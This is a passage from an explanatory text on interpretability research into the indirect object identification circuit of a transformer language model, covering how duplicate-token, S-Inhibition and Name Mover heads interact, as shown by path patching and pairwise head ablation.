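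The heads responsible for a behaviour may also do other things. On sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and the two main Duplicate Token Heads attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token. These sequences contain no names, sentences or indirect objects, so the operations are general ones that different tasks share.

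Heads with the same general label can still behave differently. When both names appear twice, 4.11 attends to them about equally, but 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that 2.2 helps determine which repeated name the model avoids. If so, 2.2 has a more specific role on these prompts than its behaviour on random tokens suggests.

### Tracing the path to the output

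The final test is whether an early head affects the answer through heads that help determine it. Wang and colleagues patched the original run with outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The early heads therefore pass the repeated name's position to the S-Inhibition Heads, which reduce the Name Movers' attention to that position.

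Ablating heads in pairs gives a simpler check. If head A acts through head B, ablating B should reduce the effect of ablating A. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-Inhibition Heads with each of the nine earlier support heads. In all 36 pairs, ablating the S-Inhibition Head reduced the effect of ablating the support head. Ablating head 5.5 normally has an effect of 1.08, but only about 0.58 once head 8.6 has been ablated. For head 3.0, the effect falls from 0.54 to about 0.38. When two heads back each other up, ablating one instead increases the effect of ablating the other.

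A path's score has to depend on how the path affects the model's answer. In the jet classifier, Rai and Ganguly scored each path by how much the later head's output changed, and paths from L0H1 had the highest scores, at 1.19 to 1.45. These scores could reflect only the size of L0H1's output. Patching only the route from L0H1 to L3H3 and recording the change in the logit difference would test whether this path matters to the answer.

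In the indirect object circuit, tracing the path also shows how a head with a general function can contribute to a specific task. Head 3.0 detects repeated tokens even in random text. The route from this head through the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers is specific to the task, and it turns the repetition signal into a choice between two names.
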